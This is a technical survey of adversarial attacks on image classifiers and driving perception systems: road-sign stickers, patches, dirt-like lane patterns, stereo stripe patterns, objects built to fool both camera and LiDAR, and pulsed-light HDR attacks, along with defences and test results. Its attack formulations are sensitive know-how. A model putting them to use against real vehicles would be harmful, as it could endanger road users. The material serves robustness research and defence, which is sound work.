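This reply defends the use of certificates to measure accuracy on a test set. The evaluator knows the true labels and counts only certificates for correct answers, so the Shadow Attack doesn't affect the published figures. But the attack does undermine the use of a certificate as a sign that a particular answer is trustworthy. Suppose a company acts automatically on certified answers and sends the rest to a person for checking. It has no true labels to compare with, so it would act on the answers for the attacked pictures without checking them. The certificate would protect the company only if the company could be sure that the attacker had changed the picture by no more than ε and that the model had been right about the original.

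*Et Tu Certifications* (2023) makes the same point more generally. A certificate doesn't show that a picture is clean, because adversarial pictures can have certificates too. The paper warns that describing certification as robustness to adversarial examples can give users a false sense of security. It also shows that certificates can help an attacker, who can skip searching within the certified radius because no change that small alters the model's label. The paper's attack, which uses this, produced the smallest adversarial change 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median size of the change by more than 10%.

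## Physical attacks on adversarially trained models

The attacks described so far alter a stored picture. A physical attacker instead alters the object itself, which the camera then photographs from distances and angles the attacker doesn't control.

### From pixels to objects

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed an attack on road signs and listed the difficulties that a physical attacker faces:

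- The attacker can alter the surface of the sign but not the background, which changes as the camera moves.
- The pattern has to work from many distances and angles and in different light, perhaps with dirt on the lens.
- A camera may not register a very small change, so the pattern has to be large or strong enough to see.
- A printer can reproduce only some colours, and reproduces those imperfectly.

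A physical attacker can change only a chosen area of the picture, but may change it by any amount. On a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, an L-infinity limit of 8/255 lets an attacker move every colour value by up to about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. A sticker that covers 5% of the picture affects only about 50 pixels, but it can turn each of them from black to white. People will see the sticker, so the attacker tries to make it look harmless. Eykholt and colleagues shaped theirs like graffiti, which is common on road signs and ignored by most drivers.

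Sharif and colleagues had already fooled face recognition with patterns printed on eyeglass frames, but under conditions where pose, distance and light changed little. A road sign is a harder target because a moving car's camera captures it from a different position in every frame.

### Designing a sticker for a stop sign

The method of Eykholt and colleagues, called Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), starts from an ordinary digital attack. For a single picture x and a target label y*, such an attack looks for a small change δ that minimises

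λ · ‖δ‖ₚ + J(f(x + δ), y*)

Here f is the classifier, and J is a loss that falls as the classifier moves towards the target label. The weight λ sets how much a large change counts against the attacker. RP2 minimises a longer expression:

λ · ‖M·δ‖ₚ + NPS + E over xᵢ in X of [ J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*) ]

The mask M is a grid with ones where the sticker will go and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying δ by M removes every change outside the sticker, so the first term measures only the size of the change within it. Raising λ produces a fainter pattern.

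NPS, the non-printability score, comes from Sharif's work on eyeglass frames. For each colour in the pattern, it multiplies the distances from that colour to every colour the printer can produce, then adds up these products across the pattern. Suppose a printer can produce only black (0) and white (1). A mid-grey of 0.5 scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, a light grey of 0.9 scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and white scores zero. Minimising the score therefore pushes the pattern towards printable colours.

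The last term accounts for changing views. X is a collection of pictures of the sign under different conditions, and Tᵢ moves, turns and resizes the pattern to match the sign in picture xᵢ. The attacker minimises the average loss over X. Suppose pattern A has a loss of 0.1 from 5 feet and 2.9 from 40 feet, while pattern B has a loss of 0.8 from both. An attacker who used only the close-up would choose A. With RP2, the attacker compares the average losses, 1.5 for A and 0.8 for B, and chooses B. If J is cross-entropy, B gives the target label a probability of about 45% at both distances, so the classifier outputs that label if no other label has a higher probability.

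This is the averaging idea behind expectation over transformation, but Athalye's group had used only computer-generated views. Eykholt and colleagues also photographed real signs from various distances and angles and in different lighting, because a simulation may miss subtle physical effects. They added artificial changes in cropping, brightness and position.

They also found that the stickers' position mattered. To choose it, they first ran the attack over the whole sign with an L1 penalty, which concentrates the change where the classifier is most sensitive. They then placed the mask over those areas and ran the attack again with an L2 penalty.

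### Stop-sign tests in the lab and on the road

Eykholt and colleagues tested RP2 on two sign classifiers without defences. LISA-CNN, a small network trained on 17 kinds of American sign, was 91% accurate on its test set. GTSRB-CNN, trained on German signs with the stop signs replaced by American ones, was 95.7% accurate.

The lab test used photographs of the altered stop sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. The road test used video from a smartphone fixed to a car. Recording started about 250 feet from the sign, and the car drove towards it at up to 20 miles per hour. The classifier labelled every tenth frame. In both tests, an attack succeeded only if the classifier gave the altered sign the chosen wrong label.

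| Attack on a stop sign | Classifier | Target label | Lab | Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster with faint changes | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 66.7% | Not reported |
| Black and white stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | GTSRB-CNN | Speed limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

The graffiti stickers failed to produce the target label at five positions, all within 10 feet of the sign, and at four of those the classifier correctly classified the sign as "stop". When an attack missed its target label, the classifier could still be wrong. On a right-turn sign with a faded arrow, it gave the target label, "stop", at 11 of 15 positions and another wrong label at the other four.

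The method also worked on Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet. The network classified a microwave oven with a single sticker on it as a phone in 90% of the pictures.

These success rates depend partly on careful cropping. The experimenters cut the sign out of each picture by hand so that it matched the pictures used to design the attack. With partly random crops, the black and white stickers produced the target label 70% of the time on LISA-CNN and still caused some error 90% of the time. On GTSRB-CNN, the rates were 60% and 100%.

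### A physical attack that needs only labels

RP2 follows the classifier's gradient, so it requires the weights. *GRAPHITE* (Feng, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2020) presents physical attacks that use only the predicted label. The first version of the method was called Survival-OPT.

Most small changes to a sticker leave the predicted label the same, so Survival-OPT submits each pattern θ under m simulated views, with different angles, distances, light and blur, and measures the share that receive the target label:

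p(θ) = (number of views given the target label) / m

With 1,000 views, this share changes gradually as the pattern changes. The attacker can then estimate a slope from random directions u, much as SPSA does with scores:

g = average over u of [ (p(θ + βu) − p(θ)) / β ] · u

For example, suppose a pattern succeeds in 620 of 1,000 views, and adding a random change u raises the count to 640. With β = 1, the slope along u is 0.02, so the attacker moves the pattern slightly in that direction. Each update took 10,000 queries to test ten random directions and another 1,000 to measure the new pattern, so a budget of 200,000 queries allowed only 18 updates.

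That was enough to get a stop sign classified as "speed limit 30" in 93.9% of the simulated views, after about 20 minutes of computation. An alternative, adapted from an existing label-only attack that minimises the size of the change, used 4.9 to 12.8 million queries and never succeeded in more than 85% of the views.

Feng and colleagues then printed the stickers and put them on a real sign. The attack succeeded in 88% of 75 still photographs and in 98.5% of the frames from drive-by videos. Eight of the nine failures in the photographs came from two positions close to the sign and far to the side, where the classifier also misread the clean sign.

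The later version of the method chooses the shape and position of the stickers automatically. It produced patterns for all 1,806 pairs of a real sign and a wrong label. These patterns worked in an average of 77.8% of simulated views, covered 16.6% of the picture and took 126,000 queries. An attacker using about 566 queries per pair could find a pattern for 92.2% of the pairs, but on average these worked in only about a fifth of the views.

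These road tests show that a physical attacker can succeed without the gradient. But the classifier had no defence, so the tests don't measure what adversarial training would have prevented.

### Are physical attacks too fragile to matter?

In the 2017 paper *No Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues tested altered road signs on object detectors, which locate and name the objects in a scene, and concluded that the attacks of the time did not fool the detectors. They argued that a pattern computed for one picture loses its effect when the camera moves. A car takes many pictures of each sign, so an error in a few of them need not affect how it drives.

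Eykholt and colleagues accept that the physical environment can destroy patterns made with purely digital methods, but argue that an attacker can account for the changing environment when designing the pattern, as RP2 does. In their road tests, the attack succeeded in at least 84.8% of frames, so a car that took a majority vote over its frames would still have misread the signs.

This answered the objection about changing views but not the one about detectors, because RP2's targets were classifiers that received cropped signs. Eykholt and colleagues report that an improved version of RP2 later fooled YOLO, a widely used detector, without any cropping. Feng and colleagues used a version of YOLO to find and crop the sign in their later tests, although they had to crop some distant frames by hand. Their attack targeted the classifier that read the cropped sign, not the detector.

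Their results also give some idea of how well simulated views predict real ones. They printed two of the later patterns and photographed each 210 times, indoors and outdoors.

| Stop sign to be read as | Success in simulated views | Success in photographs | Success in drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 30 | 86% | 95.7% | 97.5% |
| Pedestrians | 79% | 94.3% | 82.1% |

The simulation slightly underestimated the attack for both patterns. It included rotations of up to 50 degrees to either side and strong changes in brightness, which may have been harsher than the conditions in most of the photographs.

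Part of the objection still holds, however. Success varied widely with the sign and the target label. For a yield sign, the search found no pattern that made the classifier label it "stop" in any simulated view, even when the pattern could cover the whole sign. The drives were also slow, and were either straight approaches to a sign or in an empty lot. Physical attacks can survive a change of view, but success on one sign and one classifier doesn't show that an attacker can produce any error at will.

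### Adversarial patches

RP2 designs a pattern for one kind of object and a fixed place on it. An adversarial patch, which Brown, Mané and colleagues introduced, is meant to work on any object the attacker attaches it to. The attacker looks for a patch q that maximises

E over x and t of [ log P(y* | x with q placed by t) ]

where x is drawn from a set of pictures and t is a random position and rotation. Because the attacker averages over different pictures as well as different placements, the patch can't rely on the details of a particular object. It has to contain a pattern that the classifier associates with the target label strongly enough to outweigh everything else in the picture.

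Once someone has designed such a patch, anyone can print and use it without running a new attack. But it may need to cover a noticeable part of the picture, so its size is the counterpart of ε in a digital attack.

### Adversarial training against glasses and stickers

*Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) is the most direct test of whether ordinary adversarial training helps against physical attacks. Wu and colleagues simulated eyeglass frames, stop-sign stickers and patches on digital images, without printing or photographing anything, and ignored changes in viewpoint. The attacker knew the network's weights and could change the pixels within a fixed mask by any amount.

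The study compared an undefended network with two kinds of defence. One was adversarial training with PGD under an L-infinity limit, including a "curriculum" version that starts at ε = 4/255 and doubles the limit in stages. The other was randomised smoothing, which classifies a picture by a vote over noisy copies of it.

The face experiments used a network that recognised ten people with 98.9% accuracy. The simulated glasses covered 6.5% of the picture. The most robust PGD-trained network, with ε = 8/255, was less than 40% accurate under strong attacks, and its accuracy on unaltered faces fell below 70%. Smoothing did worse, with accuracy below 20% even under fairly weak attacks and often nearly zero under strong ones.

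For road signs, they applied the same sticker mask as Eykholt's group to 40 pictures of stop signs. The last two rows of the table show their own defence, training on occlusions, which the next part explains. The first column of figures gives accuracy on unaltered signs of all 16 kinds in their data, and the others give accuracy on the stop signs as the attacker takes more steps.

| Defence | All signs, no attack | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
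|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 42.5% | 32.5% | 25% |
| Curriculum PGD training, ε = 16/255 | 97.0% | 57.5% | 45% | 42.5% |
| Randomised smoothing | 98.2% | 70% | 64.5% | 62.5% |
| Training on occlusions, full search | 92.5% | 92% | 92% | 90.5% |
| Training on occlusions, gradient shortcut | 95.8% | 85% | 85.5% | 84% |

PGD training helped only a little. The difference between 25% and 42.5% is seven of the 40 signs, and this was the best of several PGD-trained networks. Most of the others did at best slightly better than no defence.

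Under a 20-step PGD attack at ε = 8/255 on signs of all kinds, the same curriculum PGD training gave 86.8% accuracy, compared with 24.7% for the undefended network. An evaluator who ran only that test would have had no reason to expect 42.5% accuracy against stickers. On faces, one smoothed network kept 83.0% accuracy under an L2 attack of length 3, but no smoothed network withstood the glasses.

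Wu and colleagues considered two explanations for why the physical attacks succeeded. Robustness to norm-limited changes might be too hard to learn, or those changes might be too unlike the physical attacks. They favoured the second because the networks were much better at resisting the attacks they had been trained on. Gradient masking isn't needed to explain the result, since the sticker and eyeglass attacks followed the networks' own gradients and succeeded by searching a different set of changes from the one used in training.

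### Training on rectangles

If the mismatch is the problem, a defender can keep adversarial training but change the perturbation set. Wu and colleagues noticed that glasses, stickers and patches all cover part of an object, so they trained networks against a rectangle that the attacker can place anywhere in the image and fill with strong noise.

Running PGD for every possible position would take too long, so the training attack works in two stages:

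1. It slides a plain grey rectangle across the picture and records where the rectangle raises the loss most.
2. It fixes the rectangle there and runs PGD on the pixels inside it.

For the small sign pictures, the search moves two pixels at a time, so it tries at most 16 × 16 = 256 positions. A faster version adds up the squared gradient within each possible rectangle and tries the grey rectangle only at the ten positions with the highest totals. The faster version lost some robustness, as the table of stop-sign results shows.

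The rectangles covered about 5% of each sign picture and 10% of each face. None had the shape of Eykholt's stickers or of a pair of glasses, so the defence had to work against shapes it had not trained on. It transferred well to the stop signs and also beat the other defences against the glasses. The 90.5% in the table comes from the best setting, but all 16 versions tested kept between 71% and 90.5% accuracy after 1,000 attack steps, more than smoothing's 62.5%.

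Ordinary PGD training had more mixed results against adversarial patches. The next table shows accuracy as the patch covers more of the image. Wu and colleagues designed each patch using 27 faces or 15 signs and placed it at random.

| Pictures and defence | Patch covers 5% | Patch covers 10% | Patch covers 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, none | 80.7% | 41.2% | 9.8% |
| Faces, curriculum PGD training | 48.3% | 34.4% | 23.5% |
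| Faces, randomised smoothing | 62.0% | 36.3% | 24.7% |
| Faces, training on occlusions | 98.7% | 97.8% | 81.2% |
| Signs, none | 75.9% | 58.6% | 33.1% |
| Signs, curriculum PGD training | 86.9% | 70.2% | 51.1% |
| Signs, randomised smoothing | 83.3% | 68.2% | 48.8% |
| Signs, training on occlusions | 90.7% | 88.4% | 72.3% |

PGD training helped at every patch size on signs, but on faces it made the network much more vulnerable to small patches and less vulnerable to large ones. A defender therefore can't assume that making a network robust to small pixel changes won't make it more vulnerable to patches.

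The face results in the table somewhat understate how well the usual defences work. With a patch covering 10% of the face, another PGD-trained network kept 53.6% accuracy and another smoothed network kept 58.8%. Both are far below the 97.8% that training on occlusions achieved.

With the new defence, accuracy still fell from 81.2% to 24.2% when the patch grew from 20% to 25% of the face. Like the networks trained with a small ε, this network withstood changes somewhat larger than those in its training and then failed abruptly. A patch that size may also hide much of what a person would need to recognise the face, so errors are less clearly the network's fault. On road signs, training on occlusions also lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 98.7% to between 92% and 98%, depending on the version.

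### How far the simulated results carry over

Wu and colleagues regard their simulated attacker as stronger than a real one because it computes a new pattern for each picture, with exact colours, whereas a real sticker has to work from every angle and survive printing. They therefore treat their accuracies as lower bounds on robustness to real attacks. That holds for the attacks they ran, but against an attacker who uses a better search or a different mask, the same accuracies are upper bounds, as with any failed attack.

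Eykholt's and Feng's road tests used undefended classifiers, and Wu's group tested defended ones only in simulation. Together, these results make it likely that stickers would fool a PGD-trained sign classifier on the road, but they don't show how often. The error rate there could well be lower than the 57.5% in the simulation.

Another mismatch is that adversarial training covers only small changes to the training pictures, such as slightly altered road signs, but an attack can start from other pictures. In *DARTS* (2018), Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues started from out-of-distribution images, which are unlike anything in the training set. For example, an attacker might alter a shop's logo until the classifier labels it a speed limit sign. Signs made this way succeeded against an adversarially trained classifier more often than ordinary adversarial signs did.

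These signs do not fit the usual definition of an adversarial example well, because a person would not see them as road signs and the classifier has no correct label to give. A system that acts on the classifier's label would still be wrong. The remedy is also different. Training with a larger ε around the training pictures would still not cover a logo, so the classifier would need some way to reject pictures that show none of its classes.

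### Certified defences against patches

Training on rectangles does not guarantee robustness to them, and Wu and colleagues left open whether anyone could certify it. Silva and Najafirad note that a certificate can cover rotations and other transformations as well as small pixel changes. A certificate against patches has to cover every image made by placing any pattern of limited size anywhere on the original.

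PGD-style bounds on each pixel are of little use here, because the pixels under the patch can take any value. Certified patch defences instead limit how much of the classifier the patch can affect. For example, a simple defence could divide a picture of 32 × 32 pixels into overlapping windows of 8 × 8, one every four pixels. Each of the 7 × 7 = 49 windows would then vote for a label using only the pixels inside it.

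A patch p pixels wide can touch at most

⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

windows in each direction, where r is the width of a window, s is the spacing between windows, and the brackets mean rounding up. A patch of 5 by 5 pixels can touch (5 + 8 − 1) / 4 = 3 windows in each direction, or 9 in all. If 35 windows vote for "stop" and 14 for "speed limit", the patch can at worst turn 9 votes, which leaves "stop" ahead by 26 to 23. No pattern in the patch can change the answer, whatever method the attacker uses to find it. If the original vote had been 33 to 16, the patch might have reversed it, so the defence could not issue a certificate.

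PatchGuard, a defence with provable robustness to patches, also uses a network in which each internal feature depends on a small region of the picture. It finds and masks abnormally large feature values instead of counting votes, because a patch that reaches only a few features needs such values to change the final label.

The guarantee holds only if the changed pixels are together. In the voting example, a patch of 25 adjacent pixels reaches 9 windows, but nine single pixels spread evenly across the picture can reach four windows each, or 36 in all. Feng and colleagues used this weakness against PatchGuard on CIFAR-10, with an attack that received only the final labels. In one example, changing ten scattered pixels changed the predicted label from dog to cat.

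For 50 randomly chosen pairs of picture and target label, they produced patterns that worked in an average of 72.5% of simulated views, using about 153,000 queries each. The patterns covered an average of 168.5 of the 1,024 pixels. This test used digital pictures, with rotations of at most 10 degrees and no changes in light, so it is weaker evidence about real objects than their road tests.

None of this contradicts PatchGuard's proof, which covers a single patch. But Eykholt's stickers were a collection of small rectangles, and an attacker who can attach one sticker can usually attach several. The designer could extend the certificate to more patches, but the winning label would then need a larger lead. In the voting example, two patches of 5 by 5 pixels can change 18 votes, so the lead would have to be more than 36 out of 49.

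This kind of certificate also assumes that the rest of the picture doesn't change. As a car approaches a sign, the distance, light and blur all change, so each new frame needs its own certificate. If the system crops the sign and rescales it to a fixed size, the sticker takes up roughly the same share of every frame. Otherwise, the sticker grows as the car gets closer. A sticker 5 pixels wide from 40 feet is about 20 pixels wide from 10 feet, which is far larger than the patch the certificate allowed for.

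## What the attacks mean for automated driving

A sticker that fools a sign classifier does no harm until a car acts on the wrong label. In most automated cars, recognising objects is only the first step:

1. Detection finds and names the objects in each camera frame.
2. Tracking links the detections from frame to frame, so the system keeps an object that the detector briefly misses.
3. Sensor fusion combines the camera's results with those of other sensors, such as radar or LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. Some cars rely on cameras alone.
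4. Planning chooses a path and a speed, and control turns them into steering and braking.
5. In a driver-assistance system, a person watches the road and can take over. A driverless car has no such check.

Later steps in the driving system can correct a detection error or pass it on. Most researchers who have studied this attacked systems with no defence against adversarial examples, so their results show which changes a robustness test has to cover but don't show that a robust model failed.

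### Why a missed sign need not mean a missed stop

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) studied how detection errors affect the car's behaviour. They printed stop signs altered by three published attacks: RP2 (the sticker method of Eykholt's group) and the later SIB and FTE. They filmed the signs from the driving lane at distances from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often four undefended research detectors found them in each part of that range. They then used these detection rates to simulate a car driving towards a stop sign. The simulated car used the planner from Baidu Apollo and the speed control from OpenPilot, both open-source driving systems.

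| Attack and detector | Success against the detector | Stop-sign violations |
|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 0% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 0% |
| SIB, YOLO v3 | 53.1% | 0% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 0% |
| SIB, Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% |

The car stopped in all ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour. The attacks worked mainly at long range, where a miss doesn't matter. At 30 miles per hour, the car needed about 15 metres to brake. SIB reduced YOLO v3's detection rate from 80.1% to 38.2% at 20 to 25 metres, but only from 100% to 90.4% at 15 to 20 metres.

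Even the lower rate gives the car several chances to detect the sign. At 30 miles per hour, a camera that takes 20 frames a second records about seven frames over 5 metres. If the car has a 61.8% chance of missing the sign in each frame, it has about a 3% chance of missing it in all seven. With a 9.6% chance per frame, that falls to less than one in ten million. These figures are only a rough guide because they assume that misses are independent, whereas successive frames look alike. In the simulation, the tracker always picked up the sign before the car reached its braking distance.

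The attackers had designed their patterns without considering the tracker, how large the sign appears as the car approaches, or where the car has to brake. Wang and colleagues then built an attack that accounts for the sign's apparent size and the braking point. It increased the violation rate by around 70%, which shows that the tracker had protected the car only from attacks designed without considering it.

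### Sign recognition in production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) gave an early warning about commercial systems. It reported that printed signs consistently fooled one production car's sign recognition in real driving, although the attackers had no access to its model. They extended the method from *DARTS*.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the security conference NDSS in 2025, tested whether such results hold for other cars. It covered four 2023 or 2024 cars from a list of five: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. The paper doesn't identify which car was left out or which result belongs to which car. The manufacturers keep their sign-recognition models secret, so outsiders don't know whether the cars had any defence.

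Researchers computed RP2, SIB and FTE patterns on two public detectors and hoped that the patterns would transfer to the car. All were hiding attacks, meant to stop the car from recognising a stop sign or a 25-mile-per-hour speed limit sign. They ran the tests on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons, at 5 miles per hour. An attack counted as a success if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed to see it, so the tests didn't measure whether a car would brake.

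Two cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits, which gave 30 combinations of attack, public detector, car and sign. Two of the 30 worked, each in all three runs, and both made the same car miss a stop sign. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the attacks' inventors tested them on other research models. FTE had transferred best in those tests, at 89.8%, but it never worked on these cars.

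Part of the explanation is how long the cars keep a detected sign in memory. In another test, Wang and colleagues showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past where it had been. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. Ordinary tracking usually keeps a missing object for less than three seconds, but these systems kept the sign until the car had passed its location.

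With a memory of this kind, an attack that hides a sign has to work during the whole approach, because one short detection is enough to store the sign, while an attack that fakes a sign has to work only once. Suppose the approach is divided into five stretches and either attack has an independent 50% chance of success in each. The hiding attack then works throughout with a probability of 0.5⁵, or 3.1%, and the faking attack works at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.5⁵, or 96.9%.

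Wang and colleagues recalculated the success of the three hiding attacks on this basis, using printed stop signs and research detectors whose weights the attacker knew.

| Attack | Average success over the approach | Success if the car stores signs |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

SIB also has a version that fakes signs. Its calculated success rate against systems with sign memory was 87.6% when the attacker had the weights and 64.2% when the pattern had to transfer from another model. Sign memory therefore makes a car easier to fool with a fake sign, even though it helps protect the car from missing a real one. A fake sign could cause sudden braking or a wrong speed limit. Wang and colleagues did not test fake signs on the production cars.

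Memory can't fully explain the cars' resistance. Every attack failed on one car that showed no such memory, and the car that missed stop signs did have it. The patterns may have transferred badly to unfamiliar models. The slow speed probably helped the cars too. At 5 miles per hour, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the 50 metres to the sign, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 miles per hour, so it has far more chances to detect the sign at least once.

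Three runs per combination are also too few to rule out occasional success. An attack that works one time in five would fail three times in a row about half the time. Wang and colleagues think occasional success is unlikely, because each run contains many separate chances for the result to vary, and it never did. They also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. However, this figure counts all sales by the five brands, and they tested at most one model from each.

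### Defences on steering models

Some experimental driving systems use a single network to turn the camera image into a steering angle, without separate detection and planning steps. In *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020) tested four defences on three research networks of this kind, using recorded road images without driving a car. The steering angle ranged from −1 to 1, and an attack counted as successful if it changed the angle by more than 0.3.

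The study used five attacks. IT-FGSM changes the image in a few steps along the gradient. Opt searches for a small change that produces the desired steering error, and AdvGAN trains a second network to generate such changes. The other two are universal versions of Opt and AdvGAN, which apply one pattern to every image.

For adversarial training, Deng and colleagues generated images with one of the attacks, added them to the training data and retrained the network. The table shows the attacks' success rates on DAVE-2, a steering network that Nvidia developed.

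| Attack | No defence | Trained on IT-FGSM images | Trained on images from the same attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT-FGSM | 31.8% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Opt | 99.3% | 98.8% | 90.3% |
| Opt, universal | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| AdvGAN | 99.5% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| AdvGAN, universal | 96.4% | 94.7% | 89.5% |

A developer who tested only with IT-FGSM would have concluded that training cut the danger by more than half. The other attacks still succeeded at least 89.5% of the time, even after the network had trained on images from those attacks.

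This doesn't show that PGD training would fail on a steering network. Mądry's PGD training generates new adversarial examples as the weights change, whereas Deng and colleagues retrained on enlarged datasets. The attacks also had different limits. IT-FGSM took five steps with ε set to 0.01, while AdvGAN could change a pixel by up to 0.3, which few networks adversarially trained on colour photographs would withstand.

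None of the other three defences stopped every attack either:

- Defensive distillation trains a new network to imitate the internal outputs of the old one. On one network, it reduced IT-FGSM's success from about 60% to nearly 10%, but it didn't stop AdvGAN.
- A monitor looked for unusual use of the car's graphics processor. It could notice IT-FGSM and Opt, which compute a new change for each frame, but universal patterns need almost no computation during the drive.
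- Feature squeezing compares the steering angle for the original image with the angle for a simplified copy. The best setting detected 78% of attacks and raised a false alarm on 5% of ordinary images. At 20 frames a second, that is about one false alarm per second.

Deng and colleagues assumed that the attacker had installed malware in the car and could alter images before they reached the network. They recommend keeping the model secret, because patterns computed on one network succeeded on another only 4% of the time on average. But the rate was 30% for one pair of networks. Deng and colleagues also did not try attacks that query the target.

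### Lane markings and the driver's reaction time

An attentive driver can correct many errors, but only if there is time. The attack in *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2021) was designed to leave the driver too little. It targeted the lane-centring function of OpenPilot, a system that drivers can install in ordinary cars. The function had no special defence. The attacker lays a patch on the road with a pattern that resembles dirt, which causes the lane-detection network to place the lane lines wrongly.

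In 80 scenarios built from recorded drives, the attack succeeded more than 97.5% of the time. It pushed the car out of its lane in 0.9 seconds on average, well under the 2.5 seconds that Sato and colleagues took as a typical driver's reaction time. In simulated driving, the attack caused a collision every time, even with automatic emergency braking. They also tested it in a real car, but they fed in a recorded attack instead of laying a patch on a road.

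A tracker that misses a sign in one frame can still detect it in a later frame before the car has to brake. But a lane-centring system steers continuously, and each wrong correction changes the car's position and what its camera records next.

### Stripes, stereo depth and sensor fusion

Cars can also measure distance with two cameras side by side. An object appears in slightly different positions in the left and right images, and the shift, called the disparity, is larger for nearer objects:

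depth = f · B / d

Here f is the focal length in pixels, B is the distance between the cameras and d is the disparity in pixels. To find d, the system searches the right image for the patch that best matches each point in the left one. Repeated patterns confuse this search. If C(x, d) measures how badly a point x matches at disparity d, a pattern that repeats every s pixels gives

C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns)

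for any whole number n, as *DepthVanish* (2025) explains. Suppose f is 1,000 pixels, the cameras are 0.3 metres apart and the true disparity is 30 pixels, so the object is 10 metres away. Stripes that repeat every 10 pixels match almost equally well at disparities of 20 and 40, which would put the object at 15 or 7.5 metres.

Researchers at the University of Florida and two Japanese universities found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and neural networks. *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) describes how they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The team used simulations and a real vehicle at a controlled test site.

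Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, points out that a striped fence could cause the same error without an attacker. Her team also developed defences. One lets conventional algorithms recognise repeated patterns and avoid wrong matches, and another changes how the neural networks respond to such patterns. The university's announcement includes no success rates for the attack or the defences. The team is due to present the full study in November 2026.

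In *DepthVanish*, the attackers had to optimise the spacing between the stripes, because a small patch with a plainly repeated pattern left the depth estimate nearly correct, at 7.1 metres for an object 7 metres away. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes a camouflage texture that covers a whole object and blends it into the background in the depth estimate. The paper reports tests with real stereo images and with a full set of driving perception software, where the attack caused missed obstacles and faulty path planning.

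A second type of sensor should catch many such errors, since stripes that confuse two cameras don't change the time a laser pulse takes to return. But an attacker can target both sensors at once. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), Cao, Wang and colleagues optimised the shape of a solid object so that neither sensor's network would detect it. Small changes to the object's surface alter both the camera image and the laser reflections. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against fusion methods from open-source driving systems, which had no special defence. The researchers 3D-printed objects and recorded them with real sensors, but they tested the effect on driving only in simulation, where the car hit the object every time.

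This result affects how much safety a second sensor adds. If a camera and a LiDAR each miss one obstacle in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both miss only one in a million. An object designed to fool both sensors makes their errors coincide, so multiplying the two miss rates no longer gives the chance that both fail.

### Pulsed light against HDR cameras

An attacker can also disturb the camera before any neural network receives the picture. Many cameras use high dynamic range (HDR) imaging, which takes several exposures of a scene in quick succession and merges them. Short exposures record the bright areas and long ones the dark areas. The merging relies on the light staying the same across all the exposures.

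Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, broke this assumption with a flashing lamp. In a simple model of merging, the camera estimates the brightness E of each point as a weighted average over the exposures. If a flash adds brightness E_f during exposure k only, the estimate becomes

E′ = E + (w_k / Σw) · E_f

where w_k is the weight of that exposure. Suppose three exposures have equal weight, the true brightness is 10 and the flash adds 60 to one of them. The estimate rises to 30. The camera may then darken the whole picture to compensate, so extra light can make the result darker.

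The effect varied widely among the cameras tested. Compared with steady light, pulsed light turned half the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro almost black but made the picture from some other cameras brighter. A camera without HDR also produced many darkened frames, so HDR merging is probably not the only cause of the darkening.

The driving test used a comma 3X, a commercial device that runs OpenPilot, in a parked car. The lamp stood 3 metres in front of the camera and pointed straight at it. With a traffic cone in view, 23% of frames showed severe darkening in the cone's area, and the cone's contrast with the background fell by up to 90.8%. A pedestrian and a speed-limit sign became brighter, with glare around them. OpenPilot normally displayed a green path on an open road and a red one when an object blocked the way, but it displayed neither under the flashing light.

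Domeke and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't observe OpenPilot's internal decisions and that their test does not establish that detection, fusion, planning or control failed. The conditions also favoured the attacker. On the iPhone, the effect at 8 metres was about a fifth of that at 2 metres, and room-level lighting of 239 lux largely suppressed it. The sunlight in Wang's tests of production cars was more than 100 times as bright as that lighting, so the attack is suited to short distances at night.

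One defence compares a picture's three exposures and discards one that doesn't fit. In tests, which used only simulated night scenes, it identified the altered exposure in all 756 cases without rejecting a clean one, and reduced the median brightness error from 60.5% to 12.6%. The attack always affected the longest exposure, which made the task easier. The prototype added 109 milliseconds per picture, but a camera at 20 frames a second has only 50 milliseconds for each.

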